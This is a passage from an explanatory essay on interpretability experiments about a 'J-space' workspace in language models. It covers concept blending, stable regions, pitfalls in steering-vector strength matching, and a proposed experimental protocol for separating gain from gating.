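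But size alone would not explain why the J-space swap had no effect at all. The two runs may have had nearly the same J-space component, in which case exchanging it would do little. The task also depended on numbers, the one category where normal-strength swaps always failed in Claude. The model may represent numbers outside the J-space, or along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. And the researchers changed only the deciding token, in layers 19 to 30 of Llama's 32, while the Claude swaps usually covered every token.

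Another possible explanation is that adopting a suggested answer is automatic, like continuing a text in Spanish. That would fit the account of Gurnee and colleagues, but they also suggest that automatic processes could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, and say they can't predict which tasks will need it. Without an independent way to identify automatic processes, calling this task automatic only restates the result.

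Kawada and Kellis also repeated the Llama test with the 25 largest features from a sparse autoencoder in place of J-lens vectors. Exchanging those features produced 75% of the full effect. A small set of directions can therefore capture most of the decision signal, but the J-lens didn't identify the right ones.

Neither study combines the J-space component of one concept with the remainder of another at a range of strengths. Gurnee and colleagues varied the strength of each part, but with one injected concept at a time. Kawada and Kellis combined parts from two runs, but varied only the number of J-lens vectors. A combined test would keep the J-space component of "soccer" at a fixed length, add the remainder of "rugby", and gradually lengthen that remainder. The remainder's natural length, nearly four times that of the component, would be especially useful to test. If the answer changed to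 rugby before the text broke down, the J-space would have higher gain but would not be a gate. The researchers would have to run the test both with and without clamping, since a strong enough remainder might change the answer only by writing "rugby" into the J-space.

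## Blending two concepts in one input, or asking for two at once

The J-space swaps replaced one concept with another in a single step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes an experiment that gradually shifts the balance between two concepts by blending two country names in the input. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to keep two things in mind at once.

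### Blending two country names

Before the first layer, a language model converts each token into a vector called its embedding. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The model receives country B when α is 0 and country A when α is 1. As with the mixtures of steering vectors described earlier, one concept gradually replaces the other, but here every layer processes the blend. Using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, the researchers raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at the blended token at every layer.

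They then measured how far each activation had moved along the straight line from the pure-B activation to the pure-A activation. In symbols, this projection share is

s(α) = (h(α) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

where h(α) is the activation for the blend, and h_B and h_A are the activations for the pure countries in the same sentence at the same layer. The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Calculating it does not require the J-lens.

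In the early layers, the share roughly equaled α, as it would if the layers were linear. From about layer 38, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 for most values of α and switched sharply at a threshold.

The researchers also measured the transition width, the increase in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90%. If the share equaled α, the width would be 0.8. The width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. Much of the sharpening therefore happened before layer 38.

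They calculated this width both for the activation's component along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what remained after they removed the 16 most active J-lens vectors. The J-lens component had a somewhat narrower transition and reached its minimum width at an earlier layer, but the remainder's transition also sharpened.

### Two peaks behind one average

For each pair of countries, Gurnee and colleagues found the value of α at which the input was most ambiguous on average, and looked at the shares in individual sentences. An average share of 0.5 could mean that every sentence has a share near 0.5, or that half have a share of 0 and half a share of 1. Only the distribution of shares can distinguish these two cases.

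| Depth | J-space component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | most shares near 0.5 | most shares near 0.5 |
| About halfway | most shares near 0 or 1 | many shares still near 0.5 |
| Middle of the range from layer 38 to 92 | two sharp peaks | two less sharp peaks |

Averaging whole curves causes a similar problem. If every sentence switches abruptly but at a different α, the average curve rises gradually. The researchers avoided this by plotting each curve relative to its own threshold.

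The two peaks show that the model had settled on one country in most sentences, but they add little to the evidence from the transition widths. The same blend in the same sentence always produces the same activation, so the differences must come from the sentences and their thresholds. For example, if the thresholds were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and each transition had a width of 0.02, about 90% of sentences would be close to one country or the other at α = 0.5. Narrower transitions produce sharper peaks, as we see in the J-space component.

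### Stable regions in other models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar switching without a J-lens. They ran two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, A for the first prompt and B for the second. They then reran the first prompt with A + α(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of α, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value.

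One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in". As α rose, the final activation hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For a pair that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the activation changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output. Prompts with similar meanings seem to share a region, though the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

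They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became steeper with model size and training, while models with random weights had nearly straight curves. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. A median curve can become steeper just because the jumps in different pairs move closer together, so they also measured the maximum slope of each curve, which increased too.

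Gurnee and colleagues compare these regions to the switching they found in Claude. One experiment measures the effect at the end of the network, while the other traces how it develops across layers. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, the jump was smoother. We'd expect this if many layers each contribute to the sharpening, because fewer layers remained.

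### Does a sharp switch need a privileged location?

Ordinary nonlinear layers can produce a sharp switch without any special location. Suppose each layer moves the share s slightly away from 0.5 by changing it to 3s² − 2s³. A share of 0.6 becomes 0.65, then 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Over the same five layers, a share of 0.4 falls to 0.03. Nonlinearity alone isn't enough, since the random models' curves are nearly straight. Training has to arrange the layers to move the share this way.

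It is harder to explain why the J-space component switches more sharply than the rest. One possibility is that MLPs amplify it more. When Gurnee and colleagues passed individual directions through the next layer's MLP, the gain for J-lens vectors rose in the middle layers to about ten times that for random directions.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why the J-lens would select such directions. They show that the size of the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction v is a product of three factors:

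‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). None of the three depends on how much activations normally vary along v, so a direction can be important in the J-lens while explaining very little variance. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that J-lens directions had more consistent effects than random directions did.

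High gain alone can't sharpen the switch, because multiplying every activation by ten also moves the two endpoints ten times as far apart, which leaves the projection share unchanged. Gain can sharpen the switch if the response also saturates. Suppose a signal rises from −1 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, and a layer multiplies it by g and then applies tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. The transition width is 0.71 when g = 1 and 0.11 when g = 10.

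Higher gain could therefore explain the sharper switch in the J-space, but the theory describes small changes to ordinary activations, and a blend of two countries may behave differently. Another possible explanation is that some of the original blend survives in later layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. The surviving part would still vary smoothly with α, and if it lay mostly outside the J-space, it would widen the remainder's transition.

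*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) looked for a link between sharp transitions and a model's architecture. Rahbar trained probes at every layer to read linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and measured how steeply their accuracy rose with depth. The average steepness was 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. This might suggest that attention helps produce sharp transitions.

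However, the measure describes how suddenly information becomes readable from one layer to the next, so a concept could become readable at a single layer and still respond smoothly to the strength of the input. By Rahbar's formula, the two averages correspond to transitions about 0.03 and 0.06 layers wide, a difference too small to detect with one measurement per layer. Stronger inputs also did not produce steeper transitions, contrary to Rahbar's prediction.

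### Holding two things in mind

In the other experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on either two concepts (for example, citrus fruits and farm animals) or a concept and an arithmetic problem (for example, citrus fruits and 3² − 2). They used the J-lens to read the activations at the copied tokens.

When the model was given two concepts, words for both appeared in the J-lens readings at the "ook" in "crookedly", and neither appeared at "on". When it was given a concept and a problem, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer, seven, appeared at "on". Over many trials, the researchers took the tokens where one task was among the top ten readings and calculated how often the other task was also in the top ten. As a control, they measured how often the other task appeared when a separate prompt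 gave the model only that task.

| Tasks | Rate of sharing a token | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Concept and computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts shared tokens about as often as expected if neither affected the other. The concept and the computed answer shared tokens less than a third as often as in the control. Because each list holds only ten readings, words for one task might push out words for the other, but that should also have made the two concepts share tokens less often.

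Part of the difference may come from the answer being weaker overall. It reached the top five somewhere in the response on 95% of trials when the model had no other task, and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept. If its presence at each token fell by the same proportion, the expected rate of sharing would drop from 0.29 to about 0.22, still well above 0.09. However, its presence at each token could have fallen further.

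Even if the exclusion is real, it doesn't show that one signal suppressed the other. The model might do the arithmetic at some tokens and return to the concept at others. Neither task affects the sentence the model has to copy, so the experiment also can't show which would determine the output if the two conflicted.

A related experiment used lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were among the top 25 J-lens readings at any one comma, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two were at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read only the first few. When a single colour followed eight animals, colours replaced most of the animal words in the readings. The J-space therefore seems to have room for many related words but few unrelated ideas.

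### The all-or-none question

These experiments partly answer a criticism from neuroscience. Global workspace theory proposes that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised brain processes can use. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, entry is all-or-none. A weak stimulus causes brief, local activity, while one above a threshold sets off a sudden, widespread response called ignition. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome.

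In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on an early draft of the J-space paper, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that "ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They asked the researchers to present a stimulus at graded strengths and check whether the J-space switched on at a threshold while earlier layers responded gradually. They also wanted to see two-peaked responses at the threshold, and interference when the model held two concepts at once.

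Gurnee and colleagues added the blending and two-task results after that draft. In later notes, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. They describe the loss of performance from doing two tasks at once as moderate, and say it is still unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

The blending results are good evidence of all-or-none selection between two concepts, but weaker evidence of all-or-none entry. As α changes, one country fades out while the other fades in, so the model always receives some country. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested showing an image at increasing contrast, which would test whether a single concept enters abruptly or gradually.

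The two peaks also differ from those in the brain, which come from repeated presentations of the same stimulus rather than from different sentences. The rest of the activation eventually had two peaks as well, so the all-or-none response isn't specific to the J-space. The interference was also selective, since two held concepts hardly affected each other.

### What a strength sweep establishes

The blending experiment shows that a small change in the relative strength of two inputs can reverse which concept dominates the later activations. The useful results are how sharp this crossover is and where it occurs, since the projection share has to go from 0 to 1 and some crossover is therefore guaranteed.

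If a pair is balanced at α = 0.6, country A needs 1.5 times the weight of country B to match it. This could be because A's embedding is shorter, later layers have a lower gain for A, or the sentence makes B more likely. The sweep can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that location causes the difference, because both countries enter at the same token and layer.

Comparing the J-space with the remainder doesn't solve this problem. Both parts respond to the same blend and usually settle on the same country, so they don't compete as they would in the test proposed earlier, which puts soccer in one part and rugby in the other.

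## Why strength and location are hard to vary independently

Blending two country names changes both signals throughout the activation. Injecting vectors directly gives more control, but adding one concept can change how strongly later layers respond to the other, and two vectors of the same length rarely affect those layers equally. Most of these problems follow from simple arithmetic, and most can be controlled for.

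### Overlap and normalisation

Suppose an activation contains 1 unit of concept A, and a researcher adds 4 units of concept B. If the two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.3, the projection on A rises to

1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

A's reading has more than doubled, although the researcher added no A. With a cosine of −0.3, the reading would instead fall to −0.2, and B would seem to suppress A. In both cases, sweeping B's strength also changes A's reading.

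Concept directions often overlap because networks store more features than they have dimensions. If an activation contains 1 unit of A and 4 units of B, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.3, the projections are 2.2 on A and 4.3 on B. The pseudoinverse used in the J-space swaps recovers the original amounts, but this only corrects the researcher's measurement. If later layers read A by projection, the value they read is still 2.2. Adding only the part of B at right angles to A keeps A's projection at 1, but it may remove a part of B that matters, so it is worth running the experiment with both the full B direction and the right-angle part.

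The cosine also poorly predicts how much the overlap matters. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models toward seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, and measured how each vector affected the other six behaviours. Every added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation. Across 1,176 measurements, the average rank correlation between the cosine and the effect on the other behaviour was only 0.29. A more reliable control is to inject B alone and measure how much the score for A changes.

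Adding B can weaken A through normalisation even when the two vectors don't overlap. If an activation has length 10 and an A component of 2, A's share is 0.20. Adding a B vector of length 20 at right angles to the activation increases the length to √(10² + 20²) ≈ 22.4, and A's share falls to 2/22.4 ≈ 0.09. A layer that normalises its input then receives less than half as much A as before.

B is still ten times as large as A after rescaling, so the same concept would win a purely linear comparison. But many parts of a network respond only above a threshold. A unit that responds only when A's share is at least 0.15 would switch off. The signals representing the question also shrink by the same factor.

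Restoring the activation to its original length doesn't help, because A's share would still be 0.09. A better control replaces B with a random vector of the same size, also at right angles to the activation. This dilutes A by the same amount without adding any B.

Whatever controls an experiment uses, the squares of A's and B's shares can't add up to more than 1 if A and B are at right angles. For example, when B's share is 0.9, A's can be at most 0.44.

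### Separating angle from length

A steering coefficient changes two things at once, the activation's angle to the concept vector and its length. If the activation has length r and a cosine of c with the concept vector, adding α units of the concept gives

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

Suppose c is 0 and α is 10. An activation of length 10 ends up with a cosine of 0.71 and becomes 41% longer, while one of length 40 ends up with a cosine of 0.24 and becomes 3% longer. The same coefficient therefore has very different effects on tokens whose activations differ in length.

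In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They trained probes on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Probes on the original and rescaled activations were about equally accurate, while probes on the lengths alone stayed near chance.

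They then set the cosine with the concept vector to a chosen value at every token and changed only the length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer improved the text's perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 but changed the measures of the concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They tested only one layer per model and lengths between 90% and 120% of the original, so the result may not hold for much larger changes.

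In a two-concept experiment, it would make sense to set the activation's total length and its cosine with each concept vector separately. These settings don't specify the rest of the added vector, which can also matter. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal change for a given input as an axis from its normal activation to one that expresses the concept. A real steering vector also has a component perpendicular to this axis. Some perpendicular directions help the concept appear and others delay it, so the cylinder around the axis has "sensitive sectors".

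Keeping more of the off-axis component made the concept appear at a lower coefficient, but the text also broke down earlier. Vector length may partly explain this, because removing the off-axis component shortens the vector. Length is a harder explanation to apply to the other result, that for pairs of inputs with the same target concept, the similarity of their axes did not predict how close the required strengths would be (a correlation of −0.034). A strength that balances two concepts on one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even if the model represents the two prompts similarly.

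### Is a location effect just a difference in gain?

MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the early layers amplify J-lens vectors barely more than random directions, and that the directions in which individual MLP neurons write are amplified barely more than random ones at any depth.

Two signals of equal length can differ in strength one layer later. If one lies along a J-lens vector and the other along a typical random direction, the first produces about ten times as much MLP output. If the first signal then dominates, the cause could be its location or its greater strength after that layer.

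Both descriptions are correct because they refer to strength at different points. The signals are equal at the injection site, so location has its effect through gain. The important disagreement is still between unequal gain and a gate.

The J-space results don't settle this. Injecting the remainder at several times the strength still produced few reports, but a tenfold difference in gain might require ten times the strength. The remainder is also not a random direction, so its gain could be higher or lower than a random direction's. The gain measurement shows how much output an MLP produces, but not whether that output is related to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that gain may depend on what else is in the activation.

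A more direct test would scale up the remainder until it changed the next layer's output as much as the J-space component did. If the model still followed the J-space component, amplification by that layer could not fully explain the result. The attention heads that copy J-space content between tokens would be good to study next.

High gain also doesn't guarantee a useful effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) isolates the directions along which a model's behaviour responds most sharply to changes in a steering vector. These directions held only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but steering along them moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. In a jailbreaking test, steering either way along them disrupted the model's behaviour.

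### Four ways to match strength

Researchers can make two signals "equally strong" in several ways, and each one answers a different question.

| What the researcher makes equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Norm | Does direction matter when two changes have the same size? |
| Projection on the concept vector | Do equal amounts of the measured concept have equal effects? |
| Position in the natural range | Which concept wins at strengths that occur in ordinary text? |
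| Downstream effect | Which change moves the output toward its concept more, for the same disruption elsewhere? |

Measuring strength by norm or by projection changes how the J-space results look. The J-space component is a small part of a concept vector, so at length one it has a projection of only about 0.25 on the whole vector, compared with 0.97 for the remainder. The naming test matched the two by norm, so the remainder had nearly four times the projection on the concept vector, yet it still did much worse.

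Matching by natural range requires measuring how much each signal varies in ordinary text. If A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has one of 5, adding 5 units is an extreme change for A and an ordinary one for B. Raj instead divides by the typical length of the whole activation, which makes layers and models easier to compare but does not show how unusual a given amount of one concept is.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match vectors by downstream effect. They run the model on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour they want to change, and scale each vector until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. They measure this shift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For a small addition of c units of a vector v, it is approximately

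½c²·vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction. A direction with one-sixteenth of the sensitivity therefore needs four times the length. The prompts have to be unrelated to the target behaviour, because equalising the effect on the target would remove the difference that the researcher wants to measure.

Matching vectors by their downstream effect is a good way to test whether a vector does more than disturb the model. Raj compared real steering vectors with random ones that had the same effect on unrelated prompts. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended choice by 8 to 17 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and the random ones by at most 1.4. But this matching may remove most of a difference in gain. If a location effect appears at equal norm and disappears at equal KL divergence, it is probably due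 to gain. An effect that appears in both comparisons needs another explanation.

Random vectors are a limited control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, so one random vector is not enough. Random directions are also almost always nearly perpendicular to the real vector. Luo and colleagues compared random vectors with vectors built from the real examples after randomly reversing the labels. About a quarter of the label-reversed vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and those more similar to it also behaved more like it (a rank correlation of 0.94). Label-reversed vectors are therefore a harder test than random ones, but partly because they contain some of the concept.

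### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Adding more of a probe's direction can suppress the concept the probe detects, although researchers who measure strength with a probe usually assume that it promotes the concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. In one attention head of Qwen 2.5 14B, a direction separated answers that favoured seeking wealth from those that did not with an AUC of 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as they added more of that direction.

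One test used three inverted vectors and three regular ones for each of 15 combinations of model and concept. To tell the two kinds apart without generating text, it steered one head and measured how later heads' readings of the concept changed. Regular vectors usually raised these readings, and inverted ones lowered them. The sign of the change correctly classified 82% of the vectors. Using it to decide when to reverse a vector improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

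The researchers searched for the strongest inverted vectors, so their 45 examples don't show how common such vectors are. The vectors also came from the outputs of single attention heads, not the residual stream. But even one inverted vector could reverse the conclusion of a two-concept experiment. If A's vector were inverted, raising its measured strength would make B win, and B would seem to have the better location. Injecting A alone would reveal the mistake.

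An average effect can also hide inputs that respond in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of these inputs separately from the slope of the average response.

A vector may promote an answer's label as well as its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao and colleagues measured a standardised effect of about 4.9 with the original answer labels and about zero with the labels reversed. With the labels reversed, the push toward the concept and the push toward the label may have cancelled out. Experiments with lettered options should therefore use both label assignments.

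A vector's effect can also depend on which answer the prompt already favours. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector that was supposed to favour correct answers. In Gemma 3 4B, it favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, whether correct or wrong. When two concepts compete, a vector might therefore add to an existing lead without promoting its own concept. Using equal numbers of prompts that initially favour A and prompts that initially favour B would reveal this.

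### Dose curves, damage and missing outcomes

Even with well-matched vectors, comparing two locations at a single strength can be misleading. Suppose a signal of strength α has an effect of α/(α + K), where K is the strength that produces half the maximum effect. Let K be 2 at location P and 20 at location Q. Although K always differs tenfold between the locations, the signal has 5.5 times as much effect at P as at Q when its strength is 2, but only 1.09 times as much when its strength is 200.

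Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in real models when comparing steering in ordinary chat and in a model that uses tools. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, and in one case it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. Pinto recommends measuring the whole curve of effect against strength and comparing midpoints. This also helps with location, because lower gain moves the midpoint to a higher strength, while a gate keeps the curve from rising at all.

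The curve has to be fitted only to strengths below the point where the model breaks down. In another of Pinto's cases, the response rose to 0.995 and then fell to about zero at a higher strength, where the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint beyond this collapse, which implied that the tool-using model needed much more steering than the chat model. The point where the measured response first crossed one half implied that it needed less. Pinto excluded the case.

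Milder damage is easier to miss. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, but accuracy on grade-school maths problems still fell by 10 points on average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the best strength below it that meets a limit on quality. When two vectors compete, this limit has to apply to both together.

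Choosing the best strength after seeing the results creates a different bias. Suppose a vector at one location succeeds on 20% of trials at every strength, and a researcher runs 50 trials at each of ten strengths. The highest observed rate will be about 29% on average. If a second location has the same success rate but is tested at only three strengths, with 50 trials each, its highest rate will average about 25%. The first location will tend to look better only because more strengths were tested there. Raj avoided this by fixing the layer and strength before testing on new examples. The average gain barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124. Damage was harder to predict, and only 9 of 24 settings stayed within a limit of one percentage point on new questions.

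Finally, scoring only one concept doesn't show what replaced it. If A's share of the answers falls from 60% to 30%, B may have gained those 30 percentage points, or the model may be giving more answers that contain neither concept. The score therefore has to cover both targets, as it does in the competing-target test, and count answers that contain both concepts or neither.

### A protocol for the crossed design

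A researcher could combine these controls in one experiment using the earlier task, in which the model outputs the number of legs an unnamed animal has. The competing concepts are "spider" (8) and "ant" (6). Location P is the J-space, and location Q is the rest of the activation. All injections use the same tokens and layers.

**Calibrate each concept alone.** The researcher splits both concept vectors and measures a dose curve for each part, up to the point where text quality drops below a limit set in advance. Suppose the midpoints are as follows (the numbers are invented):

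| | Injected in P | Injected in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2 | 20 |
| Ant | 3 | 30 |

This step also detects inverted vectors. If a part never works alone, it may contain no usable information about the concept, or a gate may block it. We could not tell which from its failure in a contest.

The researcher sweeps the ratio by keeping "spider" in P at a strength of 2 and raising the strength of "ant" in Q. If raw size decides the answer, it should change from 8 to 6 when "ant" reaches 2. If gain decides it and the two effects simply add, the answer should change at 30. If only P counts, it should never change. If the answer changes at 60, "spider" has an additional advantage that the single-concept curves did not predict, and the model may be suppressing "ant".

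If the roles are swapped, with "ant" in P at 3 and "spider" in Q, the gain hypothesis predicts a change at 20. The ratio of the strength in Q to the strength in P is 30/2 = 15 before the swap and 20/3 ≈ 6.7 after it. The geometric mean of the two ratios, √(15 × 6.7) ≈ 10, is the effect of location. The square root of their quotient, √(15/6.7) ≈ 1.5, is how much more effective a unit of "spider" is than a unit of "ant".

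**Repeat the sweep with controls.** Several are worth including:

- At least 20 random vectors replace the part in Q, some with the same norm and others with the same effect on unrelated prompts.
- A vector for "dog" replaces it in another run. This contains much of what animal vectors have in common, so if it also raises the answer 6, the effect is not specific to ants.
- One version of the sweep keeps the total length of the activation fixed, and another adds only the part of the vector at right angles to its rival.
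- Another version clamps the J-space, in case a strong signal in Q works by writing "ant" into P.

The researcher fixes the strengths and the analysis before testing on new prompts, then counts answers of 8, 6, both and neither. The logits for 8 and 6 are also useful, since they can change before the answer does. The unmodified model provides the baseline for each prompt.

| Result as "ant" gets stronger in Q | Most likely explanation |
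|---|---|
| 6 replaces 8 near the predicted strength | Unequal gain |
| "Neither" replaces 8, and random vectors have the same effect | Damage or dilution |
| 8 persists well past the predicted strength, though "ant" works alone in Q | Priority for P when the two conflict |
| 8 persists, and "ant" never works alone in Q | A gate, or no usable signal in Q |
| "Both" becomes common | The two concepts don't compete for this output |

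One pair of concepts is not enough to establish an effect of location. If ten pairs gave location factors between 8 and 12, the advantage would seem to come from the J-space itself. If the factors ranged from 1 to 100, the advantage would depend mostly on the concept, and an average of 10 would describe very few of the pairs.
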